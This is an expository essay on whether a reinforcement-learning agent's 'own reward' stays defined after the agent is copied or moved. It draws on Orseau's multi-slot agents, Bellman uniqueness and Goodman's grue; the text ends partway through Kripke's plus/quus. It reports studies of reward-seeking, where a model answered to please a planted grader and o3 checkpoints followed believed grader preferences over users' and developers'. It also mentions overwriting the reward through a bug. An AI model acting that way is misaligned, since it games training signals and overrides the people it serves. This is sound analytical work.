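# Training data that cannot distinguish rival definitions of an agent's own reward

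## What does "its own reward" mean for an agent that can be copied?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a separate process scores the result with a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Researchers sometimes describe an agent trained this way as pursuing "its own reward". If the agent has only ever run in one place, the phrase is unambiguous because there is only one reward signal it could refer to.

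Suppose engineers have trained such an agent on machine A. After every task, a scoring program on A writes a reward into a fixed memory location, and the training procedure reads it from there. The engineers then copy the agent, with its whole memory, to machine B, which has a separate scoring program and reward signal. Two agents are now running, and they were identical at the moment of copying. Which signal will each agent try to raise? Answering "its own" for both doesn't help, because that is the phrase we need to explain.

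*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of theoretical limits on AI, describes nearly the same case. Someone sends an agent over a network to a new location and mistakenly fails to delete the original. The survey assumes that each of the two agents is self-interested, with the "locus of self" in its own embodiment, and concludes that neither can perfectly control the other. Conflict is unsurprising under that assumption, but the open question here is whether copying a trained agent would divide its interests in that way.

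What "its own reward" means for an agent that can be copied affects how the agent behaves. The discussion under *Where do selfish values come from?*, a post by the decision theory writer Wei Dai, includes the example of an egoist about to be copied. One of the copies will have to choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants that copy to choose the two units for the other, but the copy, if it is the same kind of egoist, will choose the one unit for itself.

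### Policies, returns and updates

At each step, an agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick, which *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025) defines as a mapping from states to the probabilities of the available actions. One step later, the agent receives a numerical reward and a new state. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto require a goal to be outside the agent's direct control, and therefore outside the agent. This is why the scoring program in the example is separate from the agent.

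A single reward is a poor guide to an action whose benefits come late. Training procedures therefore work with the return, the sum of the rewards that follow an action, with later rewards usually counting for less. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gives it as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later adds 8.1 to the return.

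An episode is one self-contained run of activity, such as Sutton and Barto's examples of a play of a game or a trip through a maze. For a language model, it is usually one prompt and the model's reply, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes assigning a single reward to the pair. Redwood Research prefers to define an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action. If a model does a task and then reports its own mistakes for a separate score, the task and the report are two episodes.

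The training update turns returns into changes in the policy. In REINFORCE, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) counts among the earliest methods of its family, an update follows each episode. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) writes it, in slightly different notation, as

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta \sum_{k} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)\, \gamma^{k-1} G_k$$

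Here θ stands for the agent's adjustable numbers (in a neural network, its weights), η for the size of the adjustment, and π_θ(a_k | s_k) for the probability that the policy gave to action a_k in state s_k. The gradient term is the direction in which to shift θ to make that action more probable. A positive return G_k makes the action more probable in that state, a negative return makes it less probable, and a larger return in either direction produces a larger shift. The return enters the formula only as a number, and no term records whose reward it was or which machine it came from.

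### Words like "my" and "here"

An indexical expression, such as "I", "my", "here" or "now", refers to different things depending on who uses it, where, or when. Suppose Ann leaves a note on her desk that says "call my phone if the parcel comes", and Ben copies it word for word for his own desk. In Ben's note, "my phone" means Ben's phone. If Ann had written her phone number instead, Ben's copy would still direct callers to Ann.

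Software contains both kinds of reference. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Wei Dai's post, compares an agent's way of pointing at itself to a file offset, a stored number that gives the position of some data on a computer. The number still refers to the same data if the whole computer is moved, but not if the number alone is moved to a computer that holds different files. An exact copy of an agent therefore contains an exact copy of whatever inside it refers to reward, but this doesn't settle what the copied reference refers to, because it may behave like Ann's "my" or like Ann's digits.

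Calling the two agents "the same" does not help much either. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* notes that people use the word for AIs that came from the same weights, AIs with similar contexts, and AIs under the same training incentives. Copying here means making a second running agent with the same program and memory, so there are two reward signals instead of one. The agents on A and B have the same weights and start with the same memories, but their rewards come from different places.

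### Four definitions

A reward-pursuing agent's own reward is the signal it treats as the one to maximise. Laurent Orseau's paper *The Multi-slot Framework*, in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), raises the problem of what counts as this signal after the agent is copied. Orseau's agents occupy slots, numbered places that can be thought of as computers or robot bodies, and their environment can copy them from one slot to another. An ordinary agent in this framework maximises the reward it expects from its future observations, but once it can turn up in several slots, it is not obvious which observations those are. Orseau lists many candidates, including the observations at slot 1, at the agent's current slot, at the first of its copies, at all of its copies, and at the slot whose number is the t-th prime.

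On the register criterion, the agent's own reward is the number in one particular physical memory location, the one on machine A where the scoring program has always written. After the agent is copied to machine B, that location is still the same for both agents, so the agent on B would work to raise a number on a machine it does not run on. Orseau compares an agent with a fixed location to someone who wants to increase the balance of one bank account and does not care about any other.

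The lineage criterion defines an agent's own reward as the sum or average of the rewards received by all agents descended from the original by copying. Before copying, there is only one agent, so its own reward is the reward on A. Afterwards, the rewards on A and B are combined, and both agents work to increase the combined reward. One can count all descendants, count only the first copy, or take a weighted average, which requires choosing the weights. Because a plain sum may become infinite if copies multiply faster than discounting shrinks their rewards, Orseau gives equal weight to the copies made at each step, a choice the paper calls arbitrary. An agent might also count only the copies made from now on, in which case the agents on A and B would each start a separate lineage.

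Under the causal criterion, an agent's own reward is the signal that reaches and shapes that running agent. Before copying, that is the reward on A. After copying, the agent on A receives A's reward and the agent on B receives B's, so two agents with identical programs have different rewards to pursue. *Impossibility Results in AI* assumes this kind of self-interest.

Many agents learn a model of the world, which they use to predict what will happen. Under the world-model criterion, an agent's own reward is whatever quantity this model represents as the agent's reward. Before copying, that quantity matched the reward on A. After copying, both agents have the same representation, and what it refers to depends on its form. Something like "the number at that location on A" refers to the reward on A for both agents, while something like "the score I get" refers to the reward on each agent's own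 machine. Alex Meinke of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, mentions several ways a language model might represent reward: as what the grader wants, what will update its weights, or the number in a particular memory location.

A version of this question already applies to language models, since companies run many instances of one model at once. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* distinguishes a model that maximises reward only on the current training episode from one that maximises it for a larger "self", such as all models with the same weights. This larger self resembles a lineage. *The Artificial Self* likewise allows several coherent boundaries for an AI's identity, including the single instance, the model and the persona.

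### What updates the agent, what it represents, what it promotes

Three questions about the agents on A and B are easy to confuse: which signal updates each agent, what each agent represents as its reward, and what their choices promote.

The engineers' set-up determines which signal updates an agent. After copying an agent, they might train each of the two agents on the reward from its own machine, or train both on the average. If they stop training, no signal updates either agent, although both keep acting. "Reward" can also refer to more than one quantity. Redwood Research distinguishes among the reward used in the update, the reward recorded in the logs, and the score that a grading model would assign. An agent that sought the reward used in the update would exploit a bug that let it overwrite that reward, even if the logged reward stayed low.

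What an agent represents as its reward is a fact about its internal workings, whereas its target is defined by its behaviour, as whatever its choices promote, including in situations unlike those of training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the difference is visible. The prompt asked a model from late in a training run for a random odd number. It also contained what looked like a stray block of metadata, with a "grader" that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number, and answered 4. The test took place outside training, so the grader was not updating anything, but the model still represented it as the source of reward and gave an answer it would reward.

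The word "reward" is ambiguous for people as well as machines, since it can mean either a training signal or something wanted. In a talk on what reward is, de Font Reaulx observes that if reward is the signal itself, the best life consists of pressing a button to maximise it, yet people regard compulsive doomscrolling as a pathology and can resist it on reflection. On a rival view, reward is the satisfaction of goals a person has acquired, such as the flourishing of their children.

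The causal criterion identifies an agent's own reward by a signal's effect on the agent, and the world-model criterion identifies it by the agent's representation. Adopting either as a definition does not establish which reward the agent pursues. Someone could define the "own reward" of the agent on B as B's reward, and that agent might still work to raise the number on A.

### The thesis

The thesis examined here is that the training data fit four definitions of reward equally well, a condition philosophers of science call underdetermination. Throughout training there was one machine, one memory location and one agent without descendants. The number in the register, the total for the lineage, the signal that reached the agent and the quantity its world model represented as reward were therefore the same on every episode, and no episode occurred in which two of these definitions favoured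 different actions.

But the agents on A and B will act after the copy, and their actions will promote some signal. According to the thesis, if the data do not determine which one, inductive bias alone must. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit its data equally well. A person who sees 2, 4, 6 and continues with 8 has one, since endlessly many other rules also fit those three numbers. On this view, training similarly favoured some reading of "my reward" that no episode ever tested, and that reading starts to affect what the agent does when it is copied.

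All of this assumes that the agent pursues reward, and researchers dispute that assumption. The update formula makes high-scoring actions more probable, but a policy can produce those actions without representing any score. Højmark and colleagues use "reward-seeker" to mean a model that represents the process that scores it and acts on its beliefs about what that process rewards. They found signs of this in saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. When they gave the model false beliefs about what graders reward, later versions followed those beliefs more than earlier ones did, even against the stated preferences of users or developers. Reward-seeking is thus a matter of degree, and an agent that does little of it may have no "own reward" that copying could make ambiguous.

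## Why do the rival definitions agree on every episode before copying?

One can prove that rival definitions of reward fit the same training data for idealised agents. The proof needs a notation for where an agent runs and what copying does to it. The multi-slot framework of Orseau (2014) provides this notation for environments that can copy, move and delete agents as well as reward them.

### Slots and copy sets

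Each numbered slot is either empty or holds one agent. At each time step, every agent outputs an action. The environment receives these actions and chooses a copy set for each agent, meaning the slots that will hold a copy of that agent at the next step. It then sends an observation to every occupied slot, and each agent reads its reward from its observation.

Even staying in place counts as copying. If the copy set of slot 1 is {1}, the agent there stays. If it is {1, 2}, there are now two agents, and if it is {2}, the agent moves to slot 2. An empty copy set deletes the agent. Two agents can never end up in the same slot.

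The agents do not observe their slot numbers or the copy sets. An agent knows only its own history of actions and observations, and the environment copies this history along with the program. Two copies that receive the same observation therefore cannot tell which slot each is in. Orseau also assumes that agents do not affect one another, because it is still an open problem how idealised agents of this kind would interact.

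Orseau's list of possible "future observations" also includes those of the copies that get the smallest reward, all agents with exactly the same history (related or not), all agents that share an ancestor with this one, and all agents that have at some point output the action sequence 11011. An agent that followed the slot numbered by the t-th prime at step t would count the reward in slot 2 at step 1, slot 3 at step 2 and slot 5 at step 3, whoever occupied those slots. Its goal is as well defined as the others, although nobody would want to build such an agent.

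### Three agents and their value functions

Orseau works out three of these options in full. Each agent has a value function V(h, a), the discounted reward it expects if it takes action a after history h and chooses its best actions from then on. In the formulas below, which simplify Orseau's notation slightly, o is the next observation, r(o) is the reward in it, and γ is the discount factor. The history hao is h extended by a and o, and V(hao) is the value of the best next action after it. The event c_ij is the environment copying the agent in slot i to slot j, and μ denotes the environment's probabilities.

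The copy-centred agent counts the rewards of all its copies:

$$V_{\text{copy}}(h,a)=\sum_{i}P_i(h)\sum_{j}P_{ij}(h,a)\sum_{o}\mu(c_{ij},o\mid i,h,a)\,\big[r(o)+\gamma V_{\text{copy}}(hao)\big]$$

P_i(h) is the probability that an agent with history h is in slot i. If agents in two slots are certain to have that history, P_i(h) is 1/2 for each slot. P_ij(h, a) is the weight of the copy in slot j. If the environment is certain to make n copies, each has a weight of 1/n. The remaining factor, μ(c_ij, o | i, h, a), is the probability that the agent in slot i is copied to slot j and observes o there. The full expression is the averaged form of the lineage criterion.

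The static slot-centred agent counts only the reward in one predefined slot, s:

$$V_{\text{static}}(h,a)=\sum_{o}\mu(c_{ss},o\mid s,h,a,\text{always in }s)\,\big[r(o)+\gamma V_{\text{static}}(hao)\big]$$

The only copying event in this formula is c_ss, in which the agent stays in slot s, so outcomes in which it leaves the slot contribute nothing. The condition "always in s" restricts the calculation to cases in which the agent has never been anywhere else. This is close to the register criterion, with a slot in place of a memory location.

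The dynamic slot-centred agent counts the reward in whichever slot it occupies now. Because it can't observe its slot number, it has to average over the possibilities:

$$V_{\text{dyn}}(h,a)=\sum_{i}P_i(h)\,V_{\text{dyn},i}(h,a)$$

$$V_{\text{dyn},i}(h,a)=\sum_{o}\mu(c_{ii},o\mid i,h,a)\,\big[r(o)+\gamma V_{\text{dyn},i}(hao,a^{*})\big]$$

V_dyn,i is the value of the action as measured by the reward in slot i alone, and a* is the action the agent will choose at the next step, when it again maximises V_dyn. Orseau needs a* because the agent's aims can shift. Suppose an agent knows it is in slot 1, and the environment is about to copy it to slots 1 and 2 and send both copies the same observation. The copy in slot 1 will no longer know which slot it is in, so it will act for the benefit of both, and the agent must take this into account when it plans. Of the three agents, this one comes closest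 to the causal criterion, because it counts the reward that arrives where it is running.

### With one slot, the three formulas become one

Suppose the agent spends all of its training in slot 1, and the environment never copies, moves or deletes it, whatever the agent does.

Before copying, the agent can only be in slot 1, so in the copy-centred formula P_1(h) is 1 and the other terms in the sum over i are zero. Its only "copy" is itself one step later, so P_11 is 1 and the sum over j also reduces to one term. Since c_11 is certain, μ(c_11, o | 1, h, a) is the probability of observing o.

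When s equals 1 in the static formula, c_11 and the condition that the agent has always been in slot 1 are certain, so both drop out.

In the dynamic formula, P_1(h) is 1, so V_dyn equals V_dyn,1. The action the future agent will prefer is therefore also the best by today's standard, and a* becomes an ordinary maximum.

All three formulas have turned into

$$V(h,a)=\sum_{o}\mu(o\mid h,a)\,\Big[r(o)+\gamma\max_{a'}V(hao,a')\Big]$$

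This is a Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation. The three value functions all satisfy it, so they must be equal if it has only one solution. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) state in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* that the equation has exactly one bounded solution when values depend on whole histories, as they do here, and the discount factor is below 1.

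Farahmand's *Structural Properties of Markov Decision Processes* derives uniqueness from a property called contraction. Suppose two bounded functions both satisfy the equation with γ at 0.9, and let D be the largest difference between them. The rewards are the same for both functions and cancel, so the right-hand sides differ by at most 0.9D. The left-hand sides differ by as much as D. Since the two sides of the equation are equal, D is at most 0.9D, which is possible only if D is zero and the two functions are the same.

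The argument fails without discounting. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a state that the agent can never leave and where it receives no reward. With γ = 1, the equation for that state is V = V, which is true for any value of V, whereas with γ = 0.9 it is V = 0.9V, which is true only when V is zero.

The three agents therefore assign the same value to every action after every history. They also choose the same actions, because Orseau settles ties by taking the first action in a fixed order. An agent in the middle of training does not act optimally, but the three definitions still assign the same value to its policy. Replacing the maximum in the equation with the action that an imperfect policy would take again leaves only one bounded solution, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete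 Choice Models* (2025) notes for fixed policies in general.

The world-model criterion has no counterpart among Orseau's three agents, but it agrees with the other definitions before copying if the agent's learned model predicts its training rewards correctly. The quantity that the model represents as reward then equals r(o) at every step, and the same equation follows. If the model got some training rewards wrong, the agent could choose different actions.

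Training can rule out two of the definitions on Orseau's list. Slot 1 is not a prime-numbered slot, so an agent that counted only prime-numbered slots would find no reward and have no reason to prefer one action to another. An agent that counted only agents that had output 11011 would have a reason to output that sequence as early as possible, and a record of its training would show whether it did. The other seven definitions all pick out the one agent in slot 1, so no amount of training in that slot can separate them.

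The proof also requires that the environment never copy the agent, *whatever the agent does*. This is a stronger condition than the agent not having been copied so far. An agent that knew engineers would copy it next week, and counted rewards that far ahead, might already behave differently under different definitions, for example by preparing to benefit one machine or both. The definitions are guaranteed to agree only if the returns used in training stop before any copying, or if the agent gives no weight to the possibility of being copied.

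### What a million episodes leave unchanged

Imagine an observer who has a complete record of the training and wants to infer which definition of reward the agent follows. Bayes' theorem gives the odds between two definitions, D₁ and D₂, after episodes e₁ to e_n. If the episodes are independent given each definition, it reads

$$\frac{P(D_1\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{P(D_2\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}=\frac{P(e_1\mid D_1)}{P(e_1\mid D_2)}\times\dots\times\frac{P(e_n\mid D_1)}{P(e_n\mid D_2)}\times\frac{P(D_1)}{P(D_2)}$$

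The last fraction is the prior odds, which is how plausible the observer found one definition relative to the other before seeing any evidence. Each of the other fractions is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable one episode is under each definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, the evidence affects the comparison between the definitions only through these likelihood ratios.

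Both definitions assign the same values to the available actions, so the agent's choices are equally probable under both, as long as the agent turns values into actions in the same way. Every likelihood ratio is therefore 1. If the observer begins with odds of 3 to 1 for the causal criterion over the register criterion, the odds are still 3 to 1 after a million episodes, because each episode multiplies them by 1. If each episode had instead favoured the register criterion by 1%, the odds would have tipped towards it after 111 episodes and reached about 7,000 to 1 in its favour after 1,000.

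As evidence accumulates, people who began with different views normally come to agree, an effect the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the influence of the priors washing out. But two observers with different priors about how an uncopied agent's reward is defined would never come closer to agreement, however long they watched it, because each definition predicts the same number on every episode. The same is true of a learner that tries to work out from its own rewards what "my reward" refers to.

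Data can still shift the odds between the rival definitions indirectly, while other facts about the agent are uncertain. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) describes parameters about which the data are uninformative once the values of the other parameters are given. Suppose the observer thinks that agents with detailed world models are more likely than other agents to follow the world-model criterion. Evidence that this agent has such a model will then raise the odds of that criterion, even though no episode distinguishes it from its rivals. The shift comes entirely from the connection the observer assumed beforehand, and it stops once the observer is certain that the agent has the model.

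A similar problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from data such as an agent's behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that several reward functions often fit even an infinite amount of data, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from the same premise. Both also observe that this is harmless when all the candidates lead to the same outcome in the intended application. The four definitions of an agent's own reward lead to the same outcome if the agent stays on machine A, but they may lead to different outcomes after copying.

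### The copy on machine B has to choose

Suppose engineers have copied the agent from machine A to machine B, and the copy on B can take one of three actions. X gives a reward of 6 on A and 0 on B, Y gives 0 on A and 5 on B, and Z gives 4 on each machine. Suppose also that each agent knows which machine it is on, and that the copy on A would have the same three options if it were choosing.

| Definition of own reward | Copy on B chooses | Copy on A chooses |
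|---|---|---|
| Register criterion, fixed on A | X (6) | X (6) |
| Causal criterion | Y (5) | X (6) |
| Lineage criterion, summed | Z (8) | Z (8) |
| World-model criterion, "the number at that location on A" | X (6) | X (6) |
| World-model criterion, "the score I get" | Y (5) | X (6) |
| World-model criterion, "the score of every copy of me" | Z (8) | Z (8) |

The first three definitions agreed throughout training, but each leads the copy on B to make a different choice. The copy on A chooses X under both the register criterion and the causal criterion, because the register on A is also the one that receives that copy's own reward. Testing only the original agent therefore could not distinguish these two definitions.

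Under the world-model criterion, the agent's model may also be too vague to determine which reward is the agent's own. If it has a single variable for "the reward", with one value at each step, that was adequate when the world contained one reward, but now there are two and both fit the variable equally well. The copy on B will still act, but the definition no longer determines which action counts as maximising its own reward.

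Under the lineage criterion, the agent chooses Z whether it sums the two rewards or averages them, but unequal weights can change its choice. If A's reward has weight w and B's has weight 1 − w, the agent chooses Z only while w is between 1/5 and 2/3. It chooses X above that range and Y below it. An agent that gave most of the weight to the original would be hard to distinguish from one that followed the register criterion.

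The agent's knowledge of its location matters just as much. Suppose the copy follows the causal criterion but thinks it is equally likely to be running on A or on B. It then expects a reward for itself of 3 from X, 2.5 from Y and 4 from Z, so it chooses Z, as the lineage criterion would recommend. It prefers Y only if it is more than 80% confident that it is on B. The same effect occurs in Orseau's dynamic slot-centred agent, which acts for several slots when it can't tell which one it occupies.

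Orseau's framework cannot represent this example because it does not allow an agent in one slot to affect the reward in another. A version of the example does fit if the original agent makes the choice just before the environment copies it. The copy-centred agent then picks Z, and both slot-centred agents pick X if they know they are in A's slot.

### Teleportation

Orseau's companion paper, *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, tests the three agents on a different kind of choice, whether to accept a transfer to another slot in return for a reward.

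In the simpler experiment, called cut/paste in the paper, an agent that stays in its slot receives a reward R′. An agent that accepts the transfer disappears from its slot and reappears in the next one, where it receives a reward R. There is never more than one agent. The copy-centred agent always moves if R is larger than R′ and stays if R is smaller. Both slot-centred agents stay whenever R′ is positive, however large R is.

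Suppose staying gives a reward of 0.01 per step, moving gives 1, and γ is 0.9. The copy-centred agent values moving at every step at 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, and staying forever at 0.1. The slot-centred agents also value staying at 0.1, but they value moving at 0 because after the transfer they are no longer in the slot whose reward they count. They therefore stay, while the copy-centred agent moves for 100 times the reward.

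The second experiment makes the copy first and deletes the original later. An agent that declines receives R′, as before. If it accepts, the environment copies it to a new slot, where the copy receives R, while the original stays behind for one step with a reward of 0 and is then gone. (Without the deletion, this would be the accident described in *Impossibility Results in AI*.)

The slot-centred agents decline again. The copy-centred agent accepts, but only at a much higher price than before. If it never copies itself, it expects R′ at every step, which is worth R′/(1 − γ). If it always copies itself, half of the weight at each step goes to a copy with no reward and no future. The value of always copying therefore satisfies V = R/2 + (γ/2)V, which gives R/(2 − γ). It follows that the agent accepts only if

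$$R>R'\,\frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

R must be more than 11 times R′ when γ is 0.9, and more than 101 times R′ when γ is 0.99. Orseau finds this unsurprising because the agent has to take into account another agent with very poor prospects, even if that other agent exists only briefly.

The agent requires a high reward for copying because it averages the rewards of its copies. If it summed them instead, a doomed copy with a reward of 0 would not lower the total. Always copying would then be worth R/(1 − γ), and the agent would copy itself whenever R was larger than R′. If R is 5, R′ is 1 and γ is 0.9, a summing agent values copying at 50 and staying at 10, so it copies itself. An averaging agent values copying at about 4.5 and staying at 10, so it stays. The two forms of the lineage criterion agreed about X, Y and Z but disagree here, so Orseau's arbitrary choice of equal weights changes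 what the agent does.

### What AIXI does, and what habit does

Orseau compares these agents with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an optimal learner, which no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. *Where do selfish values come from?* classifies AIXI as an agent whose utility function depends on its perceptions, so its goal doesn't refer to a slot or a set of copies.

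Given a suitable and long enough history, AIXI accepts the transfer in both experiments whenever R is larger than R′, even though the original is later deleted. Orseau attributes this to a kind of anthropic effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can observe anything. Any AIXI that has been through several transfers has a history containing only the rewards that the surviving copies received, so the agent never expects to be the copy that gets deleted. In a related later result, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpreted the amount by which AIXI's probabilities can fall short of 1 as its estimate of the chance that it will die, and proved that its belief in its own survival grows over time.

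AIXI's history in the copy-then-delete experiment would look exactly the same if it had simply been moved, or if it had never gone anywhere and one button happened to give more reward. Learning versions of the copy-centred and slot-centred agents have the same difficulty. Orseau expects them to behave much like AIXI if they consider every computable environment, since nothing they observe reveals that copies exist. They can pursue their different goals only if they get information about copying from another source.

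Orseau restricts the learners to environments that copy and delete in the way just described, and leaves them uncertain only about the slot numbers. The copy-centred learner then behaves exactly as it would if it knew the true environment. But suppose R and R′ are equal, and someone forces the static slot-centred learner to follow a fixed policy for a long time before letting it choose for itself. It will keep following that policy forever, even if the policy was to accept every transfer.

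Because of the condition "always in s", this learner considers only environments in which it has been in its own slot all along. If it has accepted a thousand transfers, it assumes that accepting them kept it there. In some of the environments it still considers possible, departing from its routine would put it in the wrong slot, where nothing counts. Since the rewards are equal, it gains nothing by risking this. Two such learners with the same definition of their own reward can therefore give opposite answers to the same offer because they had different habits during training.

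### Moving without duplicating

The cut/paste experiment separates definitions of reward without creating a second agent. Once an agent has moved from A to B, its lineage has one member, which receives the reward on B, while the register on A holds a number that something else writes. An agent that followed the register criterion would keep trying to raise that number from B if it had the means. Orseau's static slot-centred agent would not try, because its formula gives no value to anything that happens after it leaves its slot.

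The causal criterion is incomplete. Once the agent is running on B, it receives the reward on B. But an agent on A deciding whether to move needs to know whether the program that resumes on B will still be "this particular running agent". If it will, the agent accepts a transfer that brings more reward, as the copy-centred agent does. Otherwise it refuses, as the dynamic slot-centred agent does.

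Engineers could therefore create episodes that separate the register criterion from the lineage criterion by moving an agent once during training and keeping the old register on A in use for another purpose. If no further move or copy was in prospect, those episodes would not separate the lineage criterion from the causal criterion, because with a single agent running on B, both would still refer to the reward on B.

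## Is this the same problem as Goodman's "grue"?

If nobody has moved or copied an agent, its training record fits several definitions of the agent's own reward equally well. Philosophers have argued about a puzzle with the same structure since Nelson Goodman published *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Goodman called it the new riddle of induction, and the usual example is the colour of emeralds.

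### Green and grue

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions about the future. Goodman's riddle is the further question of what distinguishes the generalizations people treat as supported by their instances from those they do not.

An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a chosen future date, such as 1 January 2100, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald examined so far was green and was examined before 2100, so every one of them was also grue. As *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) notes, the data support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally for as long as the date lies in the future. But an emerald first observed in 2101 will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue. No stone has to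 change colour, since a blue emerald found in 2101 would have been blue all along.

Goodman argued that grue is not a trick just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a color word needs a date depends on which words a speaker starts with. He introduced a second word, "bleen". An object is bleen if someone observes it before 2100 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. A person who grew up speaking of grue and bleen could then use a date to define our word "green": an object is green if someone observes it before 2100 and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen.

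The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* points out that even the idea of change depends on vocabulary. Suppose someone paints a green emerald blue just as 2100 begins. One observer says that it went from green to blue. Another, who speaks of grue and bleen, says that it was grue before and is still grue.

### Why people bet on green

Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. We are justified in continuing to use "green" in predictions because people have used it in a great many past predictions and have hardly ever used "grue". Goodman offered no deeper principle behind this difference in habit. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which applies the riddle to deep learning, calls this conclusion somewhat pessimistic, because for all we know the habit is a historical accident. Our ancestors found it useful to recognise green things but not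 grue ones.

W. V. O. Quine traced the preference to the learner's sense of similarity, and the encyclopedia article *Natural kind* quotes his claim that this sense is partly innate. In Quine's example, an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. The reward alone does not determine this. The animal must already find some shapes and colours more alike than others, or it could never form a habit.

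David Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, locates the difference in the properties themselves. On his view, some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things sharing them resemble one another regardless of anyone's habits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* gives examples, such as being electrically charged, which is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish. Lewis also applied naturalness to desires, which is closer to the agent's case. On his view, we should interpret a person as wanting a long life, rather than as wanting a long life unless born on a Monday and, in that case, a life that lasts an even number of weeks, even if both interpretations fit everything the person has ever done.

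### A grue-like reward

It is easy to construct a grue-like definition of reward for the agent on machine A. Suppose a "switching rule" defines the agent's own reward as the reward in register A until the agent is first copied, and the reward in register B afterwards. Nobody copies the agent during training, so the part about register B never applies. The switching rule therefore fits every training episode as well as the register criterion does, provided again that the agent gives no weight to the possibility of being copied.

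After the copy, both agents would work for the reward on B. In the earlier example with actions X, Y and Z, both would choose Y, which gives 5 on B and nothing on A. None of the four criteria leads to that pair of choices, provided the lineage criterion weights the two agents equally. But an observer who watched only the copy on B would see the choice that the causal criterion predicts.

Goodman's reply also answers the objection that the switching rule mentions a particular event, the first copy. We can define a mirror rule, under which the agent's reward is the number in register B until the first copy and the number in register A afterwards. "The reward in register A" then means whatever the switching rule picks out until the first copy, and whatever the mirror rule picks out afterwards. If we start from these two rules, the plain register criterion is the one that changes at the first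 copy.

*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* argues that a real solution has to work beyond the special case of grue. The agent's reward shows why, since a ban on words that mention dates would not exclude the switching rule, which contains no date.

### Naturalness removes the switching rule and then runs out

Entrenchment is little help with an agent. A community of speakers leaves a record of the words it used in its predictions, and "green" appears in it often. The agent's training record contains only actions and rewards. "The number in register A" and "the signal I receive" would have served the agent equally well on every episode. Entrenchment would favour whichever of these the agent had been using, but that is what we were trying to find out.

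Naturalness does better, because it counts against the switching rule, which joins two unrelated registers at an arbitrary point. It also counts against a rule that follows register A during training and Orseau's prime-numbered slots after the first copy. But it doesn't eliminate any of the four criteria, since a memory location, a line of descent, a causal connection and the content of a model are all ordinary things to refer to.

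The comparison with emeralds is weaker here. Green looks like the continuation of what we have seen and grue looks like a departure from it, but the register criterion and the causal criterion both continue something. An agent on B that works for the number in register A keeps the location of its reward the same, while one that works for the number in register B keeps the relation between its reward and itself the same.

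The causal criterion and the register criterion each seem to switch at the copy when described in the other's terms. In terms of locations, the causal criterion picks out register A for the agent on B before the copy and register B afterwards. In terms of relations, before the copy the register criterion picks out the signal that reaches the agent, and afterwards the signal that reaches someone else. Green and grue are symmetric in the same way, but here neither option is contrived.

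Naturalness might still favor one criterion, but Lewis treats it as a matter of degree, and different parts of the same paper support different answers. In one example, a lump of butter melts in a hot skillet. Lewis accepts that the motion of the skillet's molecules melted the butter, but denies that a second event, the skillet's having whatever plays the role of heat, also melted it. Many different things could play that role in other possible worlds, so the property is too disjunctive to figure in a genuine event. By that standard, "the number in register A" looks more natural than "whatever signal shapes this agent", since many different signals could shape it.

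On the other hand, Lewis thinks that people often refer to a thing as whatever they are causally acquainted with in a certain way, and that their beliefs and desires are about themselves in the same manner. Someone who wants to be rich wants to have the property of being rich. If the agent wants to be one that gets high scores, its copy on B wants the same property and can acquire it only through B's scores. This favours the causal criterion.

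The lineage criterion meets Lewis's standards for reference only in part. Lewis contrasts a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. Bruce is the better candidate for reference because he has a sharp boundary and many causal chains run through him. The agents in a lineage have no boundary around them and may be on different continents, but a causal chain of copying connects them.

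Lewis offers no scale for adding up such considerations. Measuring simplicity by program length would at least give numbers, although they would depend on the programming language.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) turns the problem into one about meaning. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, describes a person who has so far added only numbers below 57. Someone asks this person for 68 + 57, and the answer is 125. A sceptic objects that it should be 5, because by "plus" the person has always meant a different function, quus:

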